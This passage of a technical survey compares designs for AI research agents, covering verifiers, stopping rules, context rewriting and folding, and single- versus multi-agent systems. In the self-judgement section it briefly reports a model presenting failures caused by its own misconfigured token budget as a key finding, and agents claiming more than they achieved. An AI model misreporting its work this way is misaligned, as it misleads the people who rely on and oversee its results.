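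The idea of learning from a failed attempt without changing the model's parameters goes back to Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the harness adds this account to the context of the next attempt. Dutta and Hsiao's diagnoses of failed household games worked the same way.

MiroThinker-1.7 also starts again after some failures, but its new attempt begins with only the question. MiroMind argues that the old context may be misleading. Dutta and Hsiao's agent, for example, carried a false assumption into its next attempt and kept returning to the fridge for lettuce that wasn't there. After a clean start, however, the agent can spend another 300 turns on the same dead ends. A short list of rejected answers, without the reasoning behind them, might avoid both problems, but MiroMind's experiments don't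 include one.

Either kind of restart needs a sign that the attempt failed. In a game, the player can see one, such as an egg that is still cold. A research agent usually gets no such sign when its answer is wrong, and MiroThinker-1.7 restarts only when it has failed to produce a valid answer.

### What the checking added

MiroThinker-H1 scored higher than MiroThinker-1.7 on every benchmark that MiroMind reported. The figures below are percentages, except the last row, which is a score out of 100. FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of hard science problems.

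| Test | MiroThinker-1.7 | MiroThinker-H1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 74.0 | 88.2 | 14.2 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 71.5 | 79.0 | 7.5 |
| GAIA | 82.7 | 88.5 | 5.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.9 | 47.7 | 4.8 |
| Long research reports | 77.5 | 78.0 | 0.5 |

MiroMind credits the 14.2-point gain on BrowseComp to the global verifier. But that gain is the whole difference in score between MiroThinker-1.7 and H1, which has both verifiers. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports no result for the global verifier alone.

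The team tested the local verifier by itself on 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often got wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. The effect is large, but the choice of questions exaggerates it. These questions suited MiroThinker-1.7 least, so almost any agent of similar ability that searched differently would look good on them.

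By a rough calculation, the local verifier could explain about six points of the total gain on BrowseComp, since the 295 questions make up 23% of the benchmark and the gain on them was 26.4 points. If the local verifier made no difference to the other questions, the global verifier and the extra computation would account for the remaining eight points.

Much of the fall in steps may come from reaching an answer before the 300-step limit, which avoids a restart from scratch. The count includes restarts, and 1,185 steps is almost four full attempts. With the local verifier, the average run fits within a single attempt. The step count also doesn't show how many tokens the checks used.

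H1 also used 64 times the basic computation budget to score 88.2%. At the default of 16 times, it scored 85.9%, so quadrupling the computation added 2.3 points. Most users would probably not think that gain worth the expense. A natural comparison would have been to give MiroThinker-1.7 the same budget and take its most common answer, but MiroMind did not do this. Yao and colleagues found in 2022 that voting over 21 chains of thought helped even without tools, so some of H1's gain may come simply from having more attempts to choose from.

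The verifiers made almost no difference on 50 requests for long reports, as the last row of the table shows. The score for factual accuracy rose from 78.5 to 79.1, while ChatGPT's deep research, running GPT-5.4, scored 85.5. A verifier can test a short answer as a single claim and compare it with other candidates, but a long report makes many claims, and even the most complete collection of evidence can include several errors. If people mostly want reports, the gain on BrowseComp overstates how much this kind of checking helps them.

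### When to stop

An agent also has to decide when it has enough evidence. Peng and colleagues set out four conditions, any one of which ends the search:

- The model signals that it wants to stop and gives a confidence above 0.7.
- Two tool calls in a row fail.
- The estimated length of the context exceeds a limit, by default 128,000 tokens. The harness then removes the latest cycle of reasoning and observation before asking for an answer.
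- The agent has completed six cycles.

Only the first condition depends on the model's judgement. The harness applies the others regardless of the state of the research. Two failed calls may mean that the search service is down, and the agent then has to answer from what it has already found.

Before training, their agent usually stopped very early, ending 32% of its runs after one turn and 30% after two, with an average of 2.27 turns. After RL, the average was 4.28, and 32% of runs reached the six-turn limit. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 54.6% for the larger of their two models. As with MiroThinker, the training may have improved more than persistence, because the agent also settled into a regular pattern of searching for text and then looking up the image. The turn limit may now be causing early answers in some of the runs that reach it.

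The confidence threshold's usefulness depends on how closely the model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests, GPT-5's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy than GPT-4.1's was. A threshold of 0.7 might work reasonably well for GPT-5 but stop GPT-4.1 almost at random. Raising it wouldn't help much if the model outputs 0.95 for nearly everything.

A run that keeps searching without making progress is harder to detect. It can make successful calls and stay within its context limit, yet find nothing new for 50 turns. Of the four conditions, only the limit on cycles is certain to stop such a run, and it would also stop one that was about to succeed. The optional critique could help, since it checks whether a proposed search repeats an earlier one. But differently worded queries can return the same pages, so a better test might be whether the last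 few observations changed the list of possible answers.

MiroThinker-1.7 takes more or less the opposite approach. If it runs out of turns without an answer, it starts again, unless it is on its last attempt. Then it has to answer, using the best intermediate answer in its trajectory if necessary. This makes sense on a benchmark where a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer, but a person who asked the same question might prefer to hear that the agent found no good evidence.

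### A model judging its own work

A model that checks a step, a finished answer or its own confidence is often judging something it wrote itself. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

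Checking an answer against its evidence isn't always enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The figure was correct and the data supported it, so a verifier that looked only for supporting evidence would probably have accepted it. To find the mistake in the set-up, someone had to ask why so many runs were empty.

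Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, asked agents to invent a training technique that matched a recent one they had never seen. The best result achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

These tasks are much more open-ended than BrowseComp questions, which may explain why self-checking looks so much worse here than in MiroMind's results. A BrowseComp answer has to satisfy several precise conditions, which a model can test one by one. No such conditions define a good experiment or a clear chart, so the model has to rely on its own judgment. H1's tiny gain on long reports fits this explanation.

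Retrieved text can also mislead the agent even when it is true, because a page about a slightly different question can supply a wrong answer that appears well supported. A check therefore has to compare each piece of evidence with the exact wording of the question. However, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazy Grounding* that instructing an agent to do this only partly solved the problem.

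Agents sometimes catch their own errors. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents wrote and reviewed machine-learning studies. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part, 20 publicly corrected their own findings before publishing them, some more than once. It isn't clear how many errors the other agents missed. These agents had an advantage over most research agents because they could test a claim by rerunning the code. For a question about a demolished bridge, the nearest equivalent is to look for a second source that didn't copy its dates from the first.

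## IterResearch: rewriting the context at every step

MiroThinker makes room for 600 tool calls by deleting old pages from its history and keeping its thoughts. IterResearch, another method from 2025, discards the whole history after every step and keeps only a report that the model has just rewritten. Tongyi DeepResearch's second mode works the same way.

### What a growing history costs

In the plain loop, the model rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose the instructions and question take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds another 2,000. The model reads 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 200,000 at step 100. Over the whole run it reads

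2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens,

although only 200,000 of them are new text. An agent with a fixed workspace of 10,000 tokens reads 1 million over the same 100 steps. The saving comes only on long runs, since the plain loop reads less in total if the run is shorter than nine steps.

Caching lowers the price by reusing earlier computation, but it works only when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. The plain loop suits caching well because each step only adds text to the end of the history. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the plain run costs the equivalent of about 1.2 million new tokens. An agent that rewrites its workspace can reuse only the instructions and question, so its reading costs the equivalent of about 0.8 million, plus the cost of writing a new report at every step. Caching can therefore remove most or all of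 the difference in cost.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching with four models on research questions that required repeated searches. With the best setting for each model, caching cut the cost by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. Most of the saving came from the 10,000 tokens of instructions at the start of every request, so the results may not apply to runs where the history is much longer than the instructions.

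Even with caching, the whole 200,000-token history has to fit in the context window, and any misleading text in it can still affect the model's next thought.

### Does a long history make the agent worse?

Agents usually do worse as they encounter more information, though researchers disagree about the cause. In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), success rates generally fell as the amount of information increased, even though the task stayed the same.

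Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open models in a ReAct loop on three search benchmarks, with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply as trajectories grew longer, but the agents rarely filled the window. They gave up, or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt, long before that point. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, Qwen3.5 averaged only 22 tool calls and ended 53% of its runs in one of these two ways.

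Hard questions produce longer runs, so this drop doesn't prove that length is the cause. However, these endings were also common in failed runs on questions the model usually got right. They generally became more frequent as runs got longer, even among runs with a similar share of unproductive steps. Telling the model to keep searching barely helped, lowering Qwen3.5's rate from 53.4% to 53.0%.

Length may matter less than what the text contains. In the retrieval tests of *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), 32,000 tokens of visible filler did not reduce accuracy, but a single statement giving a competing value for the queried item multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The history of a long search contains many such competing values, including abandoned candidates and outdated figures.

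*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline in agents' performance to the number of steps instead. For agents carrying out long series of dependent steps with their full history, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. Compressing the history made this worse, with the odds falling by about 50%. Compression may do less harm in web research, because many of the steps are failed searches that the agent can safely forget.

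### How IterResearch works

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, give the model a workspace that contains the question q, a report S_t, and the last action with its observation. From these the model writes a thought, a new version of the report and the next action:

(τ_t, S_{t+1}, a_t) ~ π(· | q, S_t, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

The harness runs the action a_t to get the observation o_t, then builds the next workspace from the question q, the new report S_{t+1}, a_t and o_t. It discards everything else, including the thought and the old report. A fact from step 3 therefore reaches step 50 only if the model copies it into every version of the report in between. If the model keeps the report short, the workspace stays about the same size however long the run is.

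One published run has only two steps. The question, from Humanity's Last Exam, is about a laboratory colony of beetles in the family Micromalthidae, whose larvae are fed decaying wood. The task is to name the only thing an adult male will have eaten by the time it dies.

| Step | The model sees | New report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question and an empty report | The diet of adult males is still unknown; larvae and adults may differ | Google Scholar, four queries |
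| 1 | The question, that report, the queries and their results | Male larvae eat their mother, and adult males don't feed; several papers named | Answer: its mother |

The second report shows how information can change when a model rewrites it. In one paragraph, studies of the beetles' anatomy suggest that adults don't feed. Further down, the report lists this as confirmed, although the agent had seen only search results and opened none of the papers. This did no harm here, but if the run had continued, the next step would have received the word "confirmed" without the search results behind it.

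### IterResearch against the plain loop

Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to work this way and trained a plain agent on the same data. The plain agent had a window of 64,000 tokens, and IterResearch had 40,000. The scores are in per cent:

| Agent | BrowseComp | GAIA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 25.4 | 62.1 | 36.5 |
| Plain loop, trained partly on IterResearch's runs | 30.1 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
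| IterResearch, supervised fine-tuning only | 34.9 | 68.9 | 45.5 |
| IterResearch, with RL | 37.3 | 72.8 | 49.1 |

IterResearch beat the plain agent by 12.6 points on average. But the plain agent gained 5.4 points when some of its training data came from IterResearch's runs, without any increase in the amount of data. A good part of the advantage may therefore come from better research habits, which a plain agent can also learn.

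The plain agent's context window was also small. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model of the same size with more training and a 128,000-token window, scored 43.4% on BrowseComp with the plain loop. The comparison between the plain and rewriting agents is good evidence that rewriting helps when the window is small, but weaker evidence that it helps when the window is large.

IterResearch also works as a prompt, without training. With OpenAI's o3, it scored 12.7 points higher than ReAct on BrowseComp, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 it scored 19.2 points higher. These gains are less certain than they look, because the researchers took baselines such as ReAct's BrowseComp scores from earlier publications, which may have used different tools and budgets.

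The clearest advantage is that the agent can handle longer runs. The model trained on runs of at most 32 steps, yet its accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions kept rising as the researchers raised the limit from 2 steps to 2,048. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 3.5% to 42.5% in one place and from 5.5% to 50.1% in another. Even with the highest limit, the agent used only 80 steps on average.

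In the main BrowseComp test, the model generated about 376,000 tokens per question, not counting tool results, compared with 33,000 on GAIA. To discourage needless steps, the RL stage used the same kind of discount as Kimi Researcher, with γ = 0.995. This reduced the average run from 19.1 steps to 18.0 with little change in accuracy.

Each rewriting also gives the model another chance to drop a detail. *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) illustrates this with an assumed, unmeasured 1% chance of losing a given detail at each rewriting. The detail then survives 100 rewritings with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and 500 rewritings with probability below 1%. The chance of loss is presumably lower for details that already seem important. The risk is greatest for details whose importance becomes clear only later, such as the exact day a bridge opened.

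### Summarising when the window fills

An agent can rewrite its context less often by waiting until the window is nearly full. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets an ordinary ReAct agent run until its history approaches the limit. A second model then condenses the history H_t into a summary s, and the agent continues from (q, s) as if it had received a longer question.

With agents limited to 32,000 tokens, ReSum scored 4.5 points higher than ReAct on average, but the result depended heavily on the summariser. On BrowseComp, WebSailor-30B scored 12.8% with ReAct. With ReSum, it scored 12.2% when an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, 16.0% after Wu and colleagues trained that model on about 9,000 examples, and 18.8% when the larger GPT-OSS-120B wrote them.

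The benefit of compression also shrinks as the context window grows. ReSum raised Tongyi DeepResearch's BrowseComp score from 27.7% to 34.5% with a 32,000-token limit, but only from 42.2% to 44.5% with a 128,000-token limit. This fits the later result for Kimi K3, which did almost as well with its full history in a million-token window as with compression.

The same experiments include MEM1, which, like IterResearch, rewrites its memory at every step. After RL on the same 30-billion-parameter agent, MEM1 scored slightly higher than ReSum on BrowseComp (19.5% vs. 18.3%) but much lower on GAIA (35.7% vs. 48.5%). It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

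ReSum instructs its summariser to leave out anything uncertain. This keeps guesses from being recorded as facts, but it can also remove a promising lead that the agent hasn't confirmed yet. In the invented bridge example, where two pages gave different opening dates, a strict summariser might omit both dates, leaving the agent with no reason to look for a better source. Summaries can also omit sources. In one published summary, the trained summariser wrote that a conference's ranking was "confirmed by multiple CCF ranking sources" without naming any of them.

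### Folding finished subtasks

A summariser that runs when the context window is full may interrupt the agent while it is checking something. Folding methods let the agent choose when to compress, so it can finish a piece of work first.

In AgentFold, the context contains the question, a series of short summaries, and the latest step in full. At every step, the model either turns the latest step into a new summary or merges it with several earlier summaries. In one run, the model replaced 11 unsuccessful steps with a single conclusion and changed its approach. A detail kept in a separate summary can stay unchanged for the rest of the run, which avoids the repeated rewriting in IterResearch.

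After 100 steps, AgentFold's context averaged about 7,000 tokens, 92% less than ReAct's. The 30-billion-parameter agent scored 36.2% on BrowseComp with supervised fine-tuning alone, close to IterResearch's 34.9% at the same stage. WebSailor-v2, a plain agent of the same size trained on the same questions, scored 24.4% before RL. But AgentFold and WebSailor-v2 learned from different trajectories, so folding may not explain the whole gap.

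*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) gives the model two extra tools, *branch* to start a subtask and *return* to end it with a short message. The harness then deletes everything the model did during the subtask and keeps only the message. The text before the branch hasn't changed, so the cached computation for it can be reused.

They compared several methods with the same 36-billion-parameter model on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus:

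| Method | Window (tokens) | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with folding rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 32,000 | 28.6 | 44.6 | – |
| Plain loop | 327,000 | 47.8 | 54.0 | – |
| Summarising when full | 32,000, up to ten times | 38.6 | 52.7 | – |
| Context-Folding | 32,000, up to ten branches | 42.0 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

Before RL, the plain loop with a large window was the best of the four, so the model did better with its whole history than with a method it had not been trained to use. After ordinary RL, folding led by 2.7 points, or only four questions. Most of its final lead came from extra training signals that penalised long searches outside a branch, straying from a branch's subtask and failed tool calls. Folding is still useful because it matches the performance of a window ten times larger.

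Folding can make a mistake permanent. If the agent rejects a candidate because a page failed to load, the folded summary may record only that the candidate didn't fit. The agent then has no sign that the question is still open. The returned message may also give a date without identifying the page it came from.

### Deleting old tool results

The simplest option is to delete old observations but keep the thoughts and actions, as MiroThinker does. Xia and colleagues compared this with the other approaches using the same models. "Accuracy" is the average percentage over three benchmarks, and "calls" is the average number of tool calls on BrowseComp.

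| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 54.4 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 27.7 |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| At a set length, delete all results but the last | 60.3 | 40.8 | 59.5 | 46.3 |
| Keep only the last three steps' results | 60.1 | 40.5 | 59.9 | 50.3 |
| Keep the last three, and summarise at a set length | 62.9 | 46.8 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
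| Context-Folding | 64.9 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 65.8 |

Every context-management method beat the plain loop, and agents using these methods also searched much more. Xia and colleagues conclude that context management works mainly by removing the traces of failure that lead an agent to give up. Summarising and folding might do even better with more turns, because many of their runs had no answer when they reached the 100-turn limit set for all runs. Folding was the best method for Qwen3.5 but the worst context-management method for GLM-4.7, a weaker agent that may be worse at choosing subtasks.

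Deletion did about as well as summarising, with fewer calls. Its failures are also easier to notice, because the agent can still see the address of a deleted page and reopen it, whereas it can't tell when a summary is faulty. But deleting a list of search results also removes the addresses the agent never opened. Crude deletion can also hurt performance. In the ReSum experiments, cutting WebSailor-30B's history to the latest 22,000 tokens lowered its BrowseComp score from 12.8% to 10.3%.

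Like Tongyi's training, the RL for IterResearch, ReSum and Context-Folding does not reward the agent for keeping its sources. This matters little on BrowseComp but a lot in a report with citations. A safer design would store each page in a file outside the context and keep its address beside every claim that depends on it.

### Heavy Mode: several reports, one answer

Short reports also make it easier to combine several runs. In Tongyi's Heavy Mode, n agents work on the same question in parallel, each with its own evolving report. As the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes it, agent u produces a final report and an answer,

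(S^u, answer_u) = Agent_u(q), for u = 1, …, n,

and another model reads all n pairs and writes the final answer. Full trajectories would be too long for this, since two or three could overflow the window. Eight reports of 5,000 tokens each would take up only 40,000.

Heavy Mode raised Tongyi's score from 43.4% to 58.3% on BrowseComp, from 46.7% to 58.1% on the Chinese version, and from 32.9% to 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of this gain may come from having more attempts. When the team ran the ordinary agent three times on each BrowseComp question, at least one answer was correct for 59.6% of the questions. A system that always picked the right answer from three ordinary runs would have done slightly better than Heavy Mode.

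IterResearch is still a single agent, even though it rewrites its context at every step. Context-Folding is closer to a multi-agent system. Sun and colleagues accept that one could call its branches subagents, but a branch starts with everything the main thread has seen, and only one branch runs at a time.

Heavy Mode is a multi-agent system by the usual definition. It could also be described as one agent sampled several times, like the vote over 21 chains of thought in the 2022 ReAct experiments, because its agents don't communicate or divide up the work. Unlike a vote, Heavy Mode can produce an answer that no single agent found, because its final model can combine facts from different reports. That model relies on the reports because it doesn't receive the pages behind them.

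## Anthropic's Research system: a lead agent with subagents

In Tongyi's Heavy Mode, every agent works on the whole question, whereas Claude's Research feature divides the question among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the research and subagents that each search for part of the answer. This design is the main alternative to the single-agent design among deployed products.

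### From question to cited report

A run goes as follows:

1. The lead agent thinks about the question, chooses an approach and saves its plan to an external memory. It needs the saved copy because the harness truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It writes a brief for each subagent and starts them, usually three to five at a time.
3. Each subagent searches independently, often with three or more tool calls at once. After reading the results, it writes a thought about their quality and what is still missing, then refines its next query.
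4. The subagents return their findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether to start more subagents or change its strategy.
5. When the lead agent has enough, a citation agent goes through the report and the source documents and works out where the citations belong.

Each subagent therefore runs a ReAct loop of its own. The lead agent runs one too, in which starting a group of subagents is an action and their findings are the observation. Subagent i starts from its own brief b_i instead of the user's question, and returns findings R_i:

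R_i = Agent_i(b_i), for i = 1, …, n.

A detail that a subagent leaves out of its findings is lost to the rest of the system. To reduce this loss, Anthropic suggests that subagents save long outputs to files and send the lead agent only a reference. The citation agent also helps because it works from the source documents. It could find that no passage supports a claim, although Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens.

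In the 2025 version, the lead agent waits for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole run. While it waits, it can't redirect a subagent that has misunderstood its task, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other. The lead agent can change its plan only between groups, whereas a single ReAct agent can do so after every tool call.

### Writing the briefs

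At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. When a single agent writes a vague query, the poor results appear at its next step, but the problems with a lead agent's vague brief may not become apparent until the subagent has made a dozen searches.

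Anthropic now has the lead agent put four things in each brief. In one of its test questions, the task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. An invented brief for one subagent might be:

| Part of the brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | List the current board members of these ten companies |
| Output format | One line per person, with the company and the address of the page |
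| Tools and sources | Use web search; prefer company websites and official filings |
| Boundaries | Ignore the other companies and the directors' careers |

The lead agent also has to decide how much work a question needs. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules to its prompt. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents. These rules are the kind of hand-built structure that the Tongyi team wanted to keep out of its agent.

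### A large gain and a larger bill

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic did not publish the two scores, so this relative gain could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%. The multi-agent system was especially good at questions with many independent parts. On the question about board members, it found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

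Anthropic graded research output using a model judge with a rubric that covered factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use. Human testers caught problems that the automated tests missed. They noticed that early agents chose content farms, which design their pages to rank highly in search results, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic updated the prompts with advice on choosing sources, which helped.

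In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 10 times as many as a single agent for equivalent tasks, and attributes the overhead to duplicated context, messages between agents and the summaries they write for each other.

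Splitting a long run among subagents can also save tokens, because each subagent rereads a shorter history. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, a single agent reads 10.1 million tokens over 100 steps, while five subagents that take 20 steps each read 2.1 million in total. So when a team uses several times as many tokens as a single agent, the extra tokens probably go toward more research as well as coordination.

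Anthropic's early agents searched one step at a time. Running subagents and tool calls in parallel reduced the time for complex queries by up to 90%. But Anthropic also found that teams of agents often take longer overall than single agents because they do much more work. It regards thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit.

### What the token figure implies

In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp scores, token use alone explained 80% of the variance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic takes this as support for its architecture, since several context windows let a system use more tokens than one window can hold.

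The same figure weakens the case that the architecture itself caused the 90.2% gain. If performance depends mainly on how many tokens a system uses, a single agent with the same token budget might do about as well. Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule this out, because the multi-agent system presumably used several times as many tokens as the single agent. Separating the two explanations requires experiments with equal budgets, which other researchers have since run.

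Anthropic's argument for subagents was stronger in 2025, when a single agent had few good ways to continue after filling its context window. MiroThinker and IterResearch have since shown that one agent can run for hundreds of steps by deleting or rewriting its history. Separate windows are still useful for parallel work, but they are no longer the only practical way to use a large number of tokens.

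The 80% figure describes a correlation, and Anthropic doesn't say which systems or settings it compared. It comes from BrowseComp, while the 90.2% comes from a different test. Tokens also aren't all equally useful. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Cognition's objection

On 12 June 2025, the day before Anthropic published its post, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave developers the opposite advice. Yan (2025) argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents with separate contexts make conflicting decisions.

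In Yan's example, a team of agents has to build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. The subagent assigned the background misunderstands its brief and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another subagent makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. A final agent then has to combine the two.

Giving both subagents the full task and the lead agent's history would prevent some of these misunderstandings. But two subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles. Every action involves small decisions like this that aren't in the brief. Yan therefore advises developers to share full trajectories between agents and, by default, to avoid designs in which agents act without knowing what the others have decided. The simplest design that meets both conditions is a single agent.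 For very long tasks, Yan suggests adding a model that compresses the history.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, replied that the two posts have more in common than they seem to. According to a summary by Plushcap, LangChain pointed out that reading tasks are easier to run in parallel than writing tasks. Subagents can read different web pages without affecting each other, but if they write parts of one program, those parts have to fit together. Anthropic's post is consistent with this, since it advises against using teams for work in which all the agents need the same context, such as most coding. In the Research system, the subagents gather material and the lead agent puts the answer together.

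The reply answers most of the objection for research, but reading involves unstated decisions too. Suppose a user asks how nurses' pay compares in four countries, and one subagent reports basic pay while another includes overtime. If they don't report which definition they used, the lead agent will compare figures that measure different things. A single agent could make the same mistake, but its earlier choice would at least be in its context. Some questions also can't be split, such as the invented one about the demolished bridge, where no subagent could look up the bridge's dates until another had identified the engineer.

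Cognition has since changed its position somewhat. Yan (2026, *Multi-Agents*) reports that it now runs systems in which several agents contribute to a task but only one writes. Yan still considers loose networks of negotiating agents mostly a distraction, and observes that most multi-agent systems in use have read-only subagents, such as web searchers, which resemble tool calls more than collaborators.

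In one of Cognition's new systems, a second agent reviews Devin's code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it starts without any of the coding agent's context, which conflicts with the 2025 advice to share everything. According to Yan, this is because a reviewer with a short, clean context reasons better and is more likely to question the first agent's assumptions. The equivalent in research would be a checker that sees the report and its sources but not the research agent's trajectory.

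### One agent that loads what it needs

By 2026 Anthropic was also warning developers against unnecessary teams of agents. In January, it described companies that had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well. On 22 October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised companies to consider merging many of their subagents back into the main agent. In several enterprise deployments, a single agent with skills often produced better results than a team of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. The agent with skills also often did better than a single agent with all its instructions in one prompt.

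A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, which the agent loads only when it needs them. In the shopping assistants described in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), the model requests a skill and the harness returns the instructions as a tool result. This leaves the earlier context unchanged, so the harness can still reuse cached computation. Loading a skill takes an extra model call, so Shazal and Koen suggest putting anything relevant to a third or more of requests in the permanent instructions.

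An agent can load tools in the same way, searching a catalogue for the ones it needs instead of starting with every tool's description in its context. Anthropic reports that this cuts token use by up to 85% and makes the model better at choosing tools.

For example, a research agent with 40 pages about a drug in its context might need to judge a clinical trial. It can load a skill with instructions for judging trials and apply them with all 40 pages still in its context, or it can brief a specialist medical subagent that hasn't seen those pages. Shazal and Koen argue that every such handoff loses information and can also use several times as many tokens and add seconds of delay.

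Anthropic still recommends subagents under any of three conditions:

- A single agent does measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

Deep research often meets the first two conditions, and the October article still cites Anthropic's research system as an example of subagents in use. Shazal and Koen also treat deep research as an exception. They recommend that a shopping assistant delegate it to a subagent, which can read documents and hit dead ends in its own context, then return a short answer. The October advice is mainly about products in which one conversation covers many subjects, such as a customer's order, delivery and refund.

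The evidence for the advice is thin. It comes from a vendor's work with unnamed customers, not from an experiment, and Anthropic has published no scores or task counts. The October article also takes its main comparison from Shazal and Koen, so the two articles aren't independent evidence. In September the claim was that single agents with skills had "consistently" done better, and in October "consistently" became "frequently".

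*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives more detail from the October article. One customer measured about twice the speed after moving to a single agent. In an example with a support agent, merging the subagents made the system faster but broke one of its workflows. When asked about a delivery date, the main agent answered without checking, which the shipping specialist would have done. A research agent that answers from memory when it should search makes much the same mistake. Cornelißen also mentions a separate test from early October by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, which found that teams of agents hardly improved results and cost much more.

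### The same model, alone and as a team

Tests that run the same model alone and as a team are more informative about research than customer stories are. On BrowseComp, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, according to a table in R&D World that takes its Claude figures from Anthropic's system cards. Working as a team removed about a quarter of Opus 4.8's errors and nearly half of Mythos 5's. These gains are much smaller than the 90.2% improvement that Anthropic reported on its internal test in 2025.

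The system card for Mythos 5 describes several kinds of team. In one, Anthropic has three, five or ten agents work on the same task with the same tools and message each other. One of them coordinates the work and submits the answer. In another, a lead agent starts subagents and continues its own research while they work, so it no longer has to wait for a whole group to finish. The subagents see only the lead agent's instructions, but they can exchange messages with it and with each other.

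Each agent in these teams has its own limit of a million tokens, so a team of ten can use up to ten million. On BrowseComp, the lead agent could start any number of subagents, so part of a team's higher score may come from a larger token budget. Anthropic compares the designs on total tokens and delay as well as on score. It measures delay by the longest chain of work that must happen in sequence, so ten agents working in parallel can use far more tokens than one agent without appearing slower.

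### Delegation learned in training

Anthropic's 2025 system relies on prompts to tell the lead agent how to delegate. A model can also learn this through RL. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes Agent Swarm, in which the lead agent has tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks. The lead agent decides for itself how many subagents to create, when to create them and what each should do.

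The team trained only the lead agent. The subagents were earlier versions of the model with fixed parameters. If RL updated all the agents together, it would be hard to tell which of them deserved the reward, because the group can reach the right answer even when one subagent does bad work. The team therefore treated the subagents' reports as observations during training, much as Search-R1 treated retrieved text.

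The reward for a run was

r = λ_1 r_parallel + λ_2 r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures the success of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the lead agent for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to do all the work itself and never found out whether delegating would help. But this reward alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ_1 and λ_2 fell to zero during training, and by the end only the result counted.

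The team also limited the length of a run in what it calls critical steps:

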